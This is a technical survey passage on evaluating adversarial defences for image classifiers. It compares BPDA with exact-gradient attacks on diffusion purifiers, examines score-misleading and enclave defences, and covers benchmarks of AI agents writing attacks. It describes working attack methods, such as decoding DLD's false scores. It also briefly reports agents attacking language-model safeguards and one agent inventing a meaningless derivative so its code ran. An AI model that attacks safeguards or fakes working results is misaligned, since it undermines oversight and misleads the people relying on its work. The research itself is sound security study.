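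In its designers' own tests, DiffPure kept 70.64 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack with adjoint gradients, averaging over 20 draws, and 81.40 per cent under BPDA with EOT. These tests already showed BPDA to be the weaker attack by about 11 points. The designers used BPDA to compare DiffPure with other purifiers because the loops inside those defences had prevented evaluation with ordinary gradient attacks.

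The adjoint result now looks far too high as well. Du and colleagues reran the attack on a small sample and averaged 50 purifications of each altered image. By this measure, the attack barely reduced accuracy, from 93.33 per cent on clean images to 91.67 per cent. Their table gives the sample as 100 images, but these percentages fit 60.

### A shortened purifier as the stand-in

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found a better approximation of the purifier's gradient. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in many small steps or a few large ones. Their surrogate process uses few enough steps to fit in memory, so the attacker can backpropagate through it and use the resulting gradient in place of the full purifier's. The gradient is still approximate, but unlike the identity, the surrogate includes the denoising network.

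They compared BPDA with gradients taken through four defences. For DiffPure and for GDMP, a variant that guides each denoising step towards the submitted image, they took these gradients through the shortened process.

| Defence | Accuracy under BPDA (%) | Accuracy with gradients through the defence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ADP (score model with Langevin steps) | 66.91 | 33.48 |
| DiffPure | 81.45 | 46.84 |
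| GDMP | 75.59 | 24.06 |
| DISCO (not diffusion-based) | 47.18 | 0.00 |

DiffPure's measured accuracy depended on the choice of attack as well as the gradient, and was 63.60 per cent under AutoAttack but 46.84 per cent under PGD with EOT. Lee and Kim therefore recommended PGD with EOT, using direct backpropagation through the whole defence where memory allows and the shortened process otherwise. They describe this as a more specific version of the advice in a 2022 study by Croce and colleagues on adaptive test-time defences, which adjust the input or the model for each test image. According to Lee and Kim, that study stressed the importance of finding the worst-case perturbation.

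An inaccurate gradient also reversed the conclusion about SODEF, another test-time defence. Its underlying classifier had 53.69 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding SODEF appeared to raise this to 57.76 per cent when the attack used adjoint gradients. When the attack instead backpropagated directly through the full defence, accuracy was 49.28 per cent, lower than without SODEF.

### Gradient checkpointing

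Checkpointing gives the exact gradient without storing every network's internal values. It saves only the image at each step and recomputes the rest when needed. For a purifier with T steps, the procedure is:

1. Run the purifier forwards without recording the calculations inside the network. Save the image before each step and the random noise used in that step.
2. Classify the purified image, compute the loss and find its gradient with respect to the purified image.
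3. Load the image saved before the last purification step. Rerun that one step with the same noise, this time recording the calculations.
4. Multiply the gradient by the derivatives of that step, then delete the recorded calculations.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each earlier step until the gradient reaches the submitted image.

In symbols, if gₜ is the gradient with respect to the image xₜ and the purifier turns xₜ into xₜ₋₁, each backward step computes

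gₜ = (∂xₜ₋₁/∂xₜ)ᵀ gₜ₋₁

This is the ordinary chain rule, so the result differs from standard backpropagation only by rounding error. Du and colleagues compared their gradients with the standard ones and found that they agreed to within about one part in a million.

A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, so 1,500 saved images need only about 18 megabytes, and the attacker can keep them in main memory. Memory use on the graphics card then stays constant however long the purifier runs. The attack takes longer, though, because each purification step runs forwards twice. With 100 attack steps, 20 draws per step and 100 denoising steps, an attack on one image backpropagates through 200,000 denoising steps. Du and colleagues report about 18 minutes per image for DiffPure, compared with 4 minutes with Lee and Kim's shortened process and 23 with the adjoint method.

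### Successive attacks on DiffPure

Li and colleagues attacked DiffPure using checkpointing, 200 PGD steps and 20 draws per step. They listed its accuracy under this attack alongside its accuracy under earlier attacks, mostly for samples of 512 images.

| Gradient | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.40 |
| Adjoint method | 71.29 |
| Shortened process | 51.13 |
| Exact, by checkpointing | 45.83 |

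Most of the fall in accuracy comes from replacing the identity and the adjoint method with any direct derivative of the denoiser. The exact gradient lowers accuracy by another five points, or by less using Lee and Kim's own figure of 46.84 per cent for the shortened process. Neither 40 draws per step nor 400 steps made the exact attack noticeably stronger. This is better evidence than the similar test by Hill and colleagues, because this test averaged the correct gradient.

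Li and colleagues also tested other purifiers. A guided version of DiffPure kept 22.07 per cent accuracy and a method that optimises the image under a diffusion model kept 13.28 per cent, compared with 42.2 per cent for DiffPure with the same classifier. Their own defence, ADBM, retrains the diffusion model on noisy adversarial images to return the clean originals. It kept 47.7 per cent, about five points more than DiffPure, with a standard deviation of about two points on each figure.

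### Stopping at the first mistake

Another attack, DiffAttack, processes the purifier in segments to save memory and adds a loss at intermediate denoising steps, meant to disrupt the purification. Du and colleagues contradict themselves about DiffAttack, saying in one passage that it uses exact backpropagation and in another that its gradient is approximate.

DiffAttack's designers reported that DiffPure kept 46.88 per cent accuracy under their attack, but Du and colleagues measured 61.57 per cent when they ran it and averaged 50 purifications of each final image. They attribute such differences to attacks that stop at the first wrong label, which may come from a single unlucky random purification.

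A poor gradient makes a defence look stronger than it is, while stopping the attack at a chance error makes it look weaker. An evaluation can have both faults and still produce a plausible final figure. Hill and colleagues' 150-run check guarded against chance errors but not against poor gradients.

### Errors in checkpointing code

Even a method that is exact in principle needs a correct implementation. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, in *DiffBreak*, a paper presented at NeurIPS 2025, found faults in the checkpointing code behind several earlier attacks:

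- A widely used solver rounds the time values it passes to the denoising network. If the backward pass does not round them in the same way, it differentiates a slightly different step.
- Some code processed EOT draws one at a time, which was so slow that researchers used too few.
- Guided purifiers use the submitted image at every denoising step, so the input affects the output by several routes. Basic checkpointing follows only one of them.
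- Some guided purifiers need the same random noise in both passes, and reusing different noise biases the gradient. For ordinary DiffPure this makes little difference, because the added noise drops out of the derivative.

MimicDiffusion, a later defence, generates a new image from pure noise and uses the submitted image only as guidance, so the input affects the output only through that guidance. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker must differentiate it a second time, which deep-learning software does not do by default. The original evaluation omitted this route, so it had no meaningful gradient and reported about 92 per cent accuracy. Kassis and colleagues included the route and reduced accuracy to between 25 and 28 per cent under a majority vote over 128 purifications.

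They then compared BPDA against their corrected gradients on 256 images. In the first column of results, an image counts as robust only if the defence labels it correctly on all ten purifications throughout the attack. The second column uses a majority vote of the ten.

| Purifier and gradient | Correct on all ten (%) | Majority of ten (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, BPDA | 32.81 | 72.27 |
| DiffPure, earlier checkpointing code | 36.91 | Not reported |
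| DiffPure, corrected exact gradient | 17.19 | 39.45 |
| GDMP, BPDA | 27.73 | 53.52 |
| GDMP, earlier checkpointing code | 31.05 | Not reported |
| GDMP, corrected exact gradient | 7.03 | 16.80 |

The earlier code, which was supposed to give full gradients, produced weaker attacks than BPDA on both defences. The comparison is imperfect because those attacks used PGD while the others used AutoAttack. Still, an evaluator can't assume an attack is strong just because its description mentions exact gradients.

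Kassis and colleagues use a theorem to argue that exact gradients let the attacker steer the denoising network into producing images that the classifier mislabels. Their notation treats the network's weights as if they changed with the input, although they are fixed. The proof shows that the attack's gradient runs through every denoising step, but not that the attacker can produce a mislabelled image within the perturbation budget. The evidence for that comes from the experiments.

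### The case for majority voting

DiffPure purifies each image once. Kassis and colleagues object that an attacker can submit the same image again, and that systems such as spam and phishing filters do not limit the number of attempts. They therefore propose that the defence purify several copies of each image and return the most common label.

Majority voting protects images on which the attack succeeds in only a minority of draws, so DiffPure's accuracy under exact gradients is 39.45 per cent by majority vote but 17.19 per cent when a single error in ten draws counts as a failure. Voting also makes a weak attack look weaker. Under BPDA, it raises DiffPure's accuracy by almost 40 points, because many of the altered images fool the classifier only occasionally.

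Du and colleagues average logits instead of counting votes, but their argument is similar. In three trials on the same 60 images, accuracy under attack ranged from 48.33 to 58.33 per cent with a single purification and from 55.00 to 58.33 per cent with 50. They save the altered images when the attack ends, so they can purify each one any number of times without running a new attack. For the energy-based defence, this check takes 27 seconds per image, compared with 13 minutes for a full evaluation.

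### BPDA and exact gradients under the same conditions

MEFA, a May 2026 preprint by Du and colleagues, gives the most direct comparison of BPDA with exact gradients. One of its three authors, Hill, had also designed the energy-based defence. They attacked three purifiers with both methods, using the same 510 images, the same classifier, 100 PGD steps and 20 draws per step. The figures are for the average of 50 purifications.

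| Purifier | No attack (%) | BPDA with EOT (%) | Exact gradients with EOT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based diffusion (DiffPure) | 93.33 | 86.08 | 41.76 |
| DDPM | 90.79 | 76.47 | 35.48 |
| Energy-based model, retrained | 84.51 | 49.80 | 6.08 |

With 510 images, sampling error is about four percentage points either way, so it cannot explain gaps of more than 40 points. The gaps were smaller for L2 perturbations of up to 0.5. DiffPure's accuracy was 89.80 per cent under BPDA and 77.65 per cent under exact gradients, while the energy-based model's was 73.13 and 41.76 per cent.

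Averaging over 50 purifications instead of using one raised DiffPure's accuracy under BPDA from 80.39 to 86.08 per cent, but lowered it slightly under exact gradients, from 43.53 to 41.76 per cent. Averaging favours the label that is most common across purifications. Under BPDA, this was still the true label for most images, so averaging removed occasional errors. Under the exact attack, a wrong label was usually ahead for more of the images.

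### Why the identity fails for a purifier

A purified image looks much like the original, but the purifier's derivative can still be far from the identity, as with rounding. A good purifier preserves changes that turn one realistic image into another and removes most others.

Suppose that realistic images lie along a horizontal line, and the purifier keeps each point's horizontal position but reduces its height above or below the line to a hundredth. Let the classifier's gradient at the purified point be 1 horizontally and 5 vertically. BPDA with the identity moves the input mainly upwards, but the purifier removes nearly all of that movement. The exact gradient is 1 horizontally and 0.05 vertically, so it moves the input sideways. For a step of the same length, the exact gradient raises the loss about four times as much.

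More draws don't help, because the purifier removes the vertical movement every time. This fits Hill and colleagues' result, in which the attack levelled off at 20 to 30 draws. By then, averaging had removed most of the noise from the gradient, but the gradient still left out the purifier.

The derivative of one Langevin step makes the error explicit:

∂xₖ₊₁/∂xₖ = I − (τ²/2) H(xₖ)

where I is the identity matrix and H contains the second derivatives of the energy. BPDA drops the second term. With τ = 0.01, the term is tiny at each step, but the defence takes 1,500 steps. If the curvature along some direction is 40 throughout, each step multiplies a change in that direction by 0.998, and only about 5 per cent of it survives. If the curvature is −40, the change grows about twentyfold. The identity treats the two directions alike.

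### An exact gradient that is no better

The original energy-based defence is a special case because its network used leaky ReLU activations. A leaky ReLU passes positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant, here 0.05. A network with these activations is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives, and therefore H, are zero almost everywhere. The derivative of each Langevin step is then exactly I, as is the product over 1,500 steps. Du and colleagues point out that, for this defence, BPDA with the identity is the same attack as using the exact gradient.

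That doesn't make the gradient useful. As an image crosses from one flat piece to the next, ∇U jumps, and a small change to the input can alter which pieces the Langevin run visits. The derivative doesn't account for these jumps. The k-winners-take-all defence had the same problem.

Du and colleagues therefore trained a new energy-based model with a smooth activation function,

f(x) = 0.51x + 0.49√(x² + 0.01²) − 0.0049

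Its slope changes from about 0.02 to 1 in a narrow region around zero. The second derivative at zero is 49, so the backward pass now includes the bend that the leaky ReLU's derivative left out. An attack using exact gradients reduced this model's accuracy to 6.08 per cent.

The paper's summary compares that figure with the 54.90 per cent reported in 2020, which came from a different network. The like-for-like comparison is with the 49.80 per cent that the retrained model kept under BPDA. The original model kept 53.50 per cent when Du and colleagues retested it using BPDA with 50 purifications, so the two models seem about equally robust by that measure. The original is probably also much weaker than 54.90 per cent suggests, but showing this would take a successful attack on it. An attacker could try BPDA with a much finer approximation, using the smooth function's derivative in place of each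 leaky ReLU's. Du and colleagues leave defences with non-smooth activations to future work.

They also suggest that BPDA fails because gradients become very small, since five layers of leaky ReLU could multiply a derivative by 0.05⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻⁷. This explanation is less convincing because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component, and a number that size is far too large for 32-bit arithmetic to round to zero.

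### Randomness or noise removal

Some of DiffPure's apparent robustness came from randomness interfering with the attack. Nie and colleagues compared its random denoiser with one that is deterministic after the initial noise is added. Accuracy under attack was 70.64 per cent with the random denoiser and 39.86 per cent with the deterministic one, a difference they attributed to randomness.

A similar comparison under Li and colleagues' exact-gradient attack gave 45.83 and 41.21 per cent, a gap of less than five points, down from 31. The two comparisons did not use identical samplers or attacks, but the simplest explanation is that randomness had protected DiffPure mainly against a weak attack.

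In a 2024 paper, Liu and colleagues also attributed the robustness of diffusion purifiers to their randomness. Because testing one purification overstates robustness, they purified the final image 20 times and counted any error as a success for the attacker. Kassis and colleagues repeated their test with corrected gradients. DiffPure's accuracy fell by 25.39 points, to 30.86 per cent, and GDMP's by 30.42 points, to 10.55 per cent.

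DiffPure's remaining robustness doesn't seem to depend on a long or complicated purifier. Li and colleagues tested a deterministic denoiser that removes all the noise in a single step. It was 91.80 per cent accurate on clean images and 41.41 per cent accurate under attack, almost the same as with 100 steps. Backpropagating through one step needs no checkpointing, adjoint method or stand-in, so the remaining 41 per cent is less likely to come from a hidden fault in differentiating a long process.

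A purifier's robustness depends heavily on its training data. When Du and colleagues protected a CIFAR-10 classifier with a DDPM purifier trained on photographs of food, accuracy was 82.75 per cent on clean images but only 7.65 per cent under attack. With a purifier trained on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, accuracy under attack was 37.89 per cent, close to the 35.48 per cent for one trained on CIFAR-10 alone. If random noise were the main source of robustness, the food-trained purifier should have done much better under attack. This result agrees with the earlier conclusion by Lucas and colleagues that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from removing noise, although their attack probably overstated that robustness.

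### What remains under the strongest attacks

The table gives the lowest accuracy in these studies for each combination of defence and scoring rule. The ImageNet attacks could change each pixel by at most 4 brightness levels. Accuracy is even lower when one error in ten counts as a successful attack. For example, it is 10.16 per cent for DiffPure on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Dataset | Scoring | Accuracy under attack (%) |
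|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10 | Average of 50 | 41.76 |
| DiffPure, larger classifier | CIFAR-10 | Majority of ten | 38.28 |
| DDPM | CIFAR-10 | Average of 50 | 35.29 |
| GDMP, larger classifier | CIFAR-10 | Majority of ten | 14.45 |
| Energy-based model, retrained | CIFAR-10 | Average of 50 | 6.08 |
| DiffPure with ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Average of 50 | 22 |
| DiffPure with WideResNet-50-2 | ImageNet | Majority of eight | 29.69 |

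Separate groups measured DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, using different code, classifiers and scoring rules, and their figures differ by only a few points. An undefended classifier has zero accuracy under the same kind of attack, so purification by diffusion seems to make small adversarial perturbations harder to find. But DiffPure's accuracy of about 40 per cent is roughly half the accuracy measured with BPDA. The ImageNet figure of 22 per cent is less certain because it comes from 100 images.

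All these numbers are upper bounds, and attacks designed for diffusion purifiers have not lowered them much. Kassis and colleagues ran two of these attacks, DiffAttack and DiffHammer, with their own corrected gradients. Against DiffPure on CIFAR-10, DiffHammer reduced majority-vote accuracy by 1.17 points more than the standard attack, a difference of three images. It did worse than the standard attack against GDMP. DiffAttack beat the standard attack by 2.35 points against GDMP, but on ImageNet it was 9.4 points weaker against one classifier.

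Kassis and colleagues also broke DiffPure almost completely with an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which the purifier's noise does not easily hide. Even with majority voting, DiffPure kept at most 3.13 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and none on ImageNet. The attack uses a learned measure of visual similarity to limit the change, instead of a limit on each pixel, so its results can't be compared directly with the figures in the table.

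## Whether a defence that only blocks gradients counts as robust

A defence can make adversarial examples hard to find without removing any of them. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as robustness.

On the strict view, a defence that only blocks gradients is not robust, because a classifier is robust at an image only if no change within the budget fools it, however long the search takes and however much the attacker knows about the defence. In *AutoAdvExBench*, a test of whether AI agents can break published defences, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) call robustness against the strongest attack "the only metric that matters for security" and put no limit on the attacker's computation or failed attempts. The principle that a defence should not rely on secrecy comes from cryptography, where designers assume that an attacker knows the whole system except for a key. The random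 draws of a randomised defence are a kind of key, since the white-box attacker knows their distribution but not their values.

A company that runs a classifier on its own servers may argue that attackers rarely have the model's weights. They send images and see scores or labels, and the company can count their queries. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) calls the white-box assumption often unrealistic for such services. If a defence misleads these attackers, fewer attacks succeed, even though the adversarial examples still exist.

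### Rules for a public leaderboard

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, puts the strict view into practice. It runs the same suite of attacks, AutoAttack, on every entry. A fixed suite can't include an attack designed for each defence, so the organisers restrict which models may enter. A model must:

1. have gradients with respect to its input that are generally not zero;
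2. give the same output whenever it receives the same input;
3. run no optimisation loop while classifying.

A classifier that rounds its input breaks the first rule, because rounding has zero gradient almost everywhere. Random resizing breaks the second because it makes the classifier's output random, and Defense-GAN breaks the third because it runs an optimisation loop on each input. The organisers had noticed that these same few features kept standard attacks from working on many defences that later failed.

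The rules select models that AutoAttack can measure, and these are not necessarily robust. Randomised smoothing breaks the second rule because it is not deterministic, even though it comes with a proof of robustness. The k-winners-take-all network satisfies all three rules because it is deterministic, has no loop and has a non-zero gradient almost everywhere, yet its gradient is nearly useless to an attacker.

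AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and Square Attack, which uses only the model's scores. Its version for random models keeps the two PGD attacks, with EOT, and drops the others. AutoAttack doesn't build a stand-in for a step without a derivative, so it cannot replace BPDA, but it warns the user about some suspicious results, for example when Square Attack fools the model on images that the gradient attacks could not. RobustBench's organisers welcome adaptive attacks from outsiders, especially on models that trigger such a warning, because they want the best known robust accuracy for each model, according to a copy of the RobustBench documentation hosted by Ecosyste.ms.

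Adversarial training has improved a good deal by this measure. In the 2018 test of nine defences, it kept 47 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74 per cent under AutoAttack at 8/255, then a leaderboard record.

### Testing the attack instead of the defence

Two papers from 2022 offer ways to check whether an attack is working before relying on its result. Both go further than the five warning signs from 2018, which compare the success rates of different attacks.

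Pintor and colleagues, in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, examine the record of a single attack for six faults:

- The gradient is zero or missing.
- The model's prediction for the same image changes between runs.
- The attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a different image.
- The loss was still changing when the attack stopped.
- The attack fooled the substitute it was optimising against but not the real model.
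- The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation.

Each fault indicates how to repair the attack. For example, an attacker can use EOT if the prediction is unstable, or run more steps if the loss is still changing. Checking for the fifth fault would expose an attack that used a stand-in on both passes and never checked the images against the real defence.

Zimmermann and colleagues, in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test the attack on a problem with a known answer. For each image, they keep most of the defended network but replace its last layer with a small two-class one, fitted so that points near the image fall in one class and at least one point within the perturbation budget falls in the other. This guarantees that an adversarial example exists, so an attack that often misses it is too weak to support a claim of robustness. The original attacks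 failed this test for 11 of 13 published defences, while the stronger attacks that had broken those defences passed.

An attack must pass these tests, but passing does not prove that it is strong enough to show whether a defence is robust. The modified network may be easier to attack than the real one, and an attack can pass all six of Pintor and colleagues' checks and still miss adversarial examples that a better search would find.

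### Misleading an attacker who sees only scores

A score-based attacker works without gradients. It tries a change to the input, checks the returned scores, and keeps the change if the margin falls. The margin is the score of the originally predicted class minus the highest score among the other classes, and the predicted label changes when the margin goes below zero. Square Attack works this way, changing a randomly placed square of pixels at each try.

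A defender can mislead the attacker by returning a false margin without changing the label. A 2022 defence called AAA, short for Adversarial Attack on Attackers, divides the range of margins into intervals and reverses the values within each one. With intervals of width 6, a true margin of 5 appears as 1 and a true margin of 4 appears as 2, so the attacker rejects a change that lowers the true margin from 5 to 4 because it appears to raise it. But an attacker who knows this can keep the changes that appear to raise the margin.

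Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, set out to mislead attackers who search in either direction. Their defence (DLD) also divides the true margin L into intervals of width τ. If b is the bottom of the current interval and u = L − b is the position within it, DLD returns one of two values:

high: b + hτ + (1 − h)u

low: b + hτ − hu

The constant h lies between 0 and 1. Many narrow bands within each interval determine which formula applies, so a slight change to the image can switch formulas. A smaller true margin gives a smaller returned margin on the high branch but a larger one on the low branch.

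Suppose DLD uses Fu and colleagues' settings of τ = 6 and h = 0.3, and the attacker's current image has a true margin of 11, which DLD returns as 6.3 on the low branch. A better image with a true margin of 9 comes back as either 6.9 or 9.9. Both values look worse than 6.3, so the attacker rejects the better image. To make progress, the attacker needs a single change that takes the true margin below 6.

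Fu and colleagues tested four versions of Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet images, with changes of up to 0.05 per pixel value and at most 2,500 queries. The table gives the accuracy of one network, WideResNet-50. The noise defence adds random noise to the input and mislabels 4.2 per cent of these images even without an attack.

| Version of Square Attack | No defence (%) | Random noise (%) | AAA, first version (%) | DLD (%) |
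|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6 | 53.3 | 73.4 | 72.3 |
| Reverses direction when it stalls | 5.9 | 55.7 | 22.2 | 71.9 |
| Sometimes accepts a worse image | 36.4 | 53.1 | 70.8 | 64.8 |
| Accepts worse images less often over time | 58.1 | 56.2 | 61.9 | 60.9 |

DLD's lowest accuracy, 60.9 per cent, is the best worst-case result in the comparison. Fu and colleagues present it as a Nash equilibrium between attacker and defender, but it isn't one even within this table, because a defender facing the attack in the last row would do slightly better with AAA. More importantly, that attack is weak. It leaves an undefended network at 58.1 per cent accuracy, while the standard attack reduces the same network to 1.6 per cent. Because DLD's worst case comes from this weak attack, it is little evidence of how DLD would perform against a strong one.

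A much better attack follows from DLD's formulas. Within an interval starting at b, the high branch returns values above b + hτ and the low branch returns values below it. These ranges do not overlap, so an attacker who knows τ and h can tell which branch produced a value and solve for the true margin. For example, a returned value of 6.3 is 0.3 above the start of its interval at 6. Since 0.3 is below hτ = 1.8, the value came from the low branch, and the true margin is 6 + (1.8 − 0.3)/0.3 = 11. The attacker can decode every answer without extra queries, then run the standard attack as if DLD were absent. Fu and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot tell the branches apart, and they do not try to do so in any of their four attacks.

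The strict view allows a defender to keep τ and h private as a secret key, but two constants in a narrow range are easy to guess. The attacker can make a series of tiny changes to one image, decode the answers with different pairs of constants, and keep the pair for which the margin changes smoothly.

Fu and colleagues also prove a limit on the standard attack, for a version of DLD that picks the high branch at random with probability p. If the true margin starts at τ or above and no single step can change it by more than ε, the attack succeeds with probability at most

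p^⌊(τ − ε)/ε⌋

even with unlimited queries. With τ = 6, ε = 1 and p = 0.5, that is about 3 per cent. Against the attack that reverses direction, they prove only that it must reverse a certain number of times on average. With the same values the minimum is two, which would hardly inconvenience anyone. Neither theorem covers an attacker who decodes the answers.

### Gradient confusion

Javeri and colleagues choose the false scores more carefully. Their gradient confusion defence uses the network's own derivatives to work out which way an attacker wants to go. It then looks for a set of class probabilities whose implied gradient points as far as possible from the true one, while keeping the same top label and staying close to the original probabilities. If f is the true gap between the top two probabilities and f̃ is the gap the attacker sees, the defence tries to minimise

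⟨∇ₓf, ∇ₓf̃⟩

The defence is deterministic, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a query and averaging the answers. A black-box attacker can't undo it with a formula, as with DLD, because the false scores depend on derivatives the attacker doesn't have. The defence adds about 15 per cent to classification time.

The attacks had 1,000 queries per image. On CIFAR-10, the L∞ version of Square Attack succeeded on 99.38 per cent of images without a defence and 30.71 per cent with gradient confusion. The defence cut the L2 version's success rate from 87.76 to 4.15 per cent. It did less well on a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) trained on ImageNet, where the L∞ attack succeeded on 33.83 per cent of images, compared with 26.74 per cent for AAA.

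Two adaptive attacks on the transformer had success rates of 24.04 and 30.12 per cent, and Javeri and colleagues treat the second as the worst case. If these attacks used the L∞ limit, both did worse than the ordinary attack. One did so because it applied EOT, averaging ten outputs for each image. The defence is deterministic, so those outputs were identical and nine out of ten queries were wasted. The other, Pendulum, exploits patterns in the defence. It raised the success rate against AAA from 26.74 to 40.53 per cent, but it was not designed for gradient confusion.

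The measured gradients suggest that a better attack exists. For ten ImageNet images, the average angle between the true gradient direction and the one the attacker sees ranged from 24.5 to 84.4 degrees, with many near 50. The defence aimed to exceed 90 degrees, where following the visible direction would move the attacker the wrong way. At 50 degrees, a small step along the visible direction still achieves about 64 per cent of the best possible reduction in the margin. For an attack that tries random directions, Javeri and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrong decision is at least the angle divided by 180 degrees, less a correction for step size. At 50 degrees that is about 28 per cent, a rate that slows the search but leaves most decisions right.

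Their other theorem concerns attacks that estimate a gradient from scores. It gives an upper bound on how far such an attack can be from converging, and the defence raises that bound. A higher upper bound does not show that the attack takes longer. Fu and colleagues make the same objection to the theory behind an earlier noise defence, whose designers proved an upper bound when they needed a lower one.

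On CIFAR-10, the L∞ Square Attacks that succeeded needed 11 queries on average, compared with 112 without a defence. The search apparently either succeeds within a few queries or gets stuck. An attacker could therefore use the 1,000 queries for many short searches from different random starts instead of one long search.

False scores also harm honest users. Javeri and colleagues set a limit of 0.5 on the total change to the probabilities, where 2 is the largest possible. But the measured change on ImageNet averaged 0.58 and reached 1.25, perhaps because the method rescales the probabilities after optimising them. A doctor or a bank using the confidence score would get a seriously distorted one.

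Neither defence changes the label, so neither affects an attacker who uses only labels, as Fu and colleagues state for DLD. For the same reason, neither defence can stop adversarial examples made on another network and transferred.

### Hiding the first layers in hardware

Some attackers own the device that runs the model. In federated learning, a server sends a model to many phones or computers, each trains it on local data, and the server combines the updates. Anyone with such a device can read the model from memory and run a white-box attack.

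In *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments*, Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber (2023) propose PELTA, a defence that puts the model's first few layers in an enclave, a part of the processor that the device's owner cannot inspect. The enclave hides those layers' weights, intermediate values and derivatives. The attacker can backpropagate from the loss to the first visible layer but not from there to the pixels, because the chain rule requires the hidden derivatives.

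Enclaves have limited memory, as little as 30 megabytes in some cases, so PELTA hides only a very small part of a large model. For one vision transformer, it hides 1.34 per cent of the model, which takes about 15 megabytes.

BPDA is the obvious way to attack PELTA, and Queyrut and colleagues discuss it at length. Every operation has a usable derivative, but the attacker can't see it and has to use a substitute. They tested a weak one, which uses random weights to enlarge the gradient at the first visible layer to the size of the image. On CIFAR-10 images that each model had classified correctly, the strongest of their five attacks on single models at 0.031 reduced that transformer's accuracy to zero without PELTA and to 90.6 per cent with it. The convolutional networks kept only 57 to 60 per cent with PELTA, because their early layers preserve the layout of the image, so even a randomly weighted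 enlargement sends some of the gradient to roughly the right place.

These results show that an arbitrary stand-in is often not good enough. BaRT's evaluation had the same weakness, and its measured robustness fell sharply once attackers had the correct derivatives. Queyrut and colleagues leave two attacks for future work, training a stand-in and borrowing the early layers of a published model. The second seems especially promising because many projects start from a public network and adjust it.

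The transformer layers that PELTA hides only cut the image into patches, multiply each patch by a fixed matrix and add constants, so their derivative is just that matrix. PELTA also hides their output, but the next layer runs outside the enclave and takes it as input. If the attacker can read it there, linear regression on known images will recover the matrix, and with it the exact gradient.

Queyrut and colleagues do not claim that their defence protects against black-box attacks. This is a large gap in this setting, because attackers run the model on their own devices, where no server counts their queries.

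### Slower attacks and limited queries

Athalye and colleagues argue that slowing an attack does not make a defence more robust. This is sound when the attacker has a copy of the model, because the computation then runs on the attacker's hardware, where the defender can't limit it. An exact-gradient attack on DiffPure takes about 18 minutes per image, which makes it tedious for a researcher to test 10,000 images but would not stop an attacker who needs only one.

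Slowing an attack can protect a hosted model if the defender also limits queries, which is possible because they pass through the defender's system. In Javeri and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the L∞ Square Attack needed 112 queries per success against an undefended model, so a limit of 1,000 would barely restrict it. A defence that made every attack take ten times as many queries would not stop the attacker by itself, because the attacker could keep querying. With both in place, the typical attack would need 1,120 queries and reach the limit before succeeding.

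A query limit is difficult to enforce because an attacker can open several accounts. The attacker can also look for the adversarial example on another model. Papernot and colleagues' substitute attacks on the Amazon and Google classifiers needed only 800 queries, fewer than the limits in both 2026 papers, though they made large changes to the images. The attacks used only labels, which DLD and gradient confusion leave correct. An attacker with a suitable public network may not need to query the target at all before submitting the final image.

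Some systems look for suspicious patterns in a user's past queries, such as many nearly identical images. Fu and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of defence, but it could provide the limit that a defence needs if it only slows attacks.

Queyrut and colleagues suggest that an attacker facing PELTA has limited time, because the server keeps sending out new versions of the model and the attack has to finish before the current one is obsolete. This argument is less convincing, because adversarial examples for one version are likely to transfer to the next.

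### Automating adaptive attacks

Attacking a defence can also require expertise. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues studied thirteen defences and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. If so, a defence that needs a new attack has some protection, because few people can design one. But in 2021, Yao and colleagues published a tool that automates part of the work, and AI agents can now read a defence's code and write an attack on it.

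AutoAdvExBench measures how well AI agents can break defences. Carlini and colleagues collected 51 implementations of published defences, along with 24 simplified ones from a course on evaluating robustness. Of 211 suitable papers with public code, they could get the defences from only 46 working. An agent receives the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images. It succeeds if the model's accuracy falls below half its normal level.

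The agents work in four stages. The counts below are for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best single model on published defences in the 2025 preprint.

| Stage | Completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model correctly | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a useful single-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out a successful iterative attack | 11 |

Many of the failures involve the problem that BPDA addresses. When an agent could run a defence but not differentiate it, the cause was almost always a step with no simple differentiable version. In one case, an agent made up a derivative for such a step, using the sum of the input pixels, and the code ran but produced a useless gradient. When a gradient existed but did not lead to a successful attack, the agents never found the right fix.

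Other failures had little to do with robustness. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that don't exist in that version.

The agents' results improved quickly. In the later conference version of the paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30 per cent of the published defences. Several agents together broke 37 per cent of the published defences and 87 per cent of the simplified ones. These agents date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones can do at least this well.

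A perfect attacker would not score 100 per cent either, because the benchmark counts an attack as a failure if it leaves the defence above half its accuracy on clean images. An adversarially trained network with 85 per cent clean accuracy and a true robust accuracy of 47 per cent would stay above that threshold under any attack. The benchmark also includes defences with published attacks, which an agent may have seen in training. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this helped much, because giving the agents the attack paper did not noticeably improve their results.

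Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Claudini* describes agents that devised new attacks on language model safeguards and beat existing methods. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, finds that no automated tool is yet accepted as matching human experts on production code.

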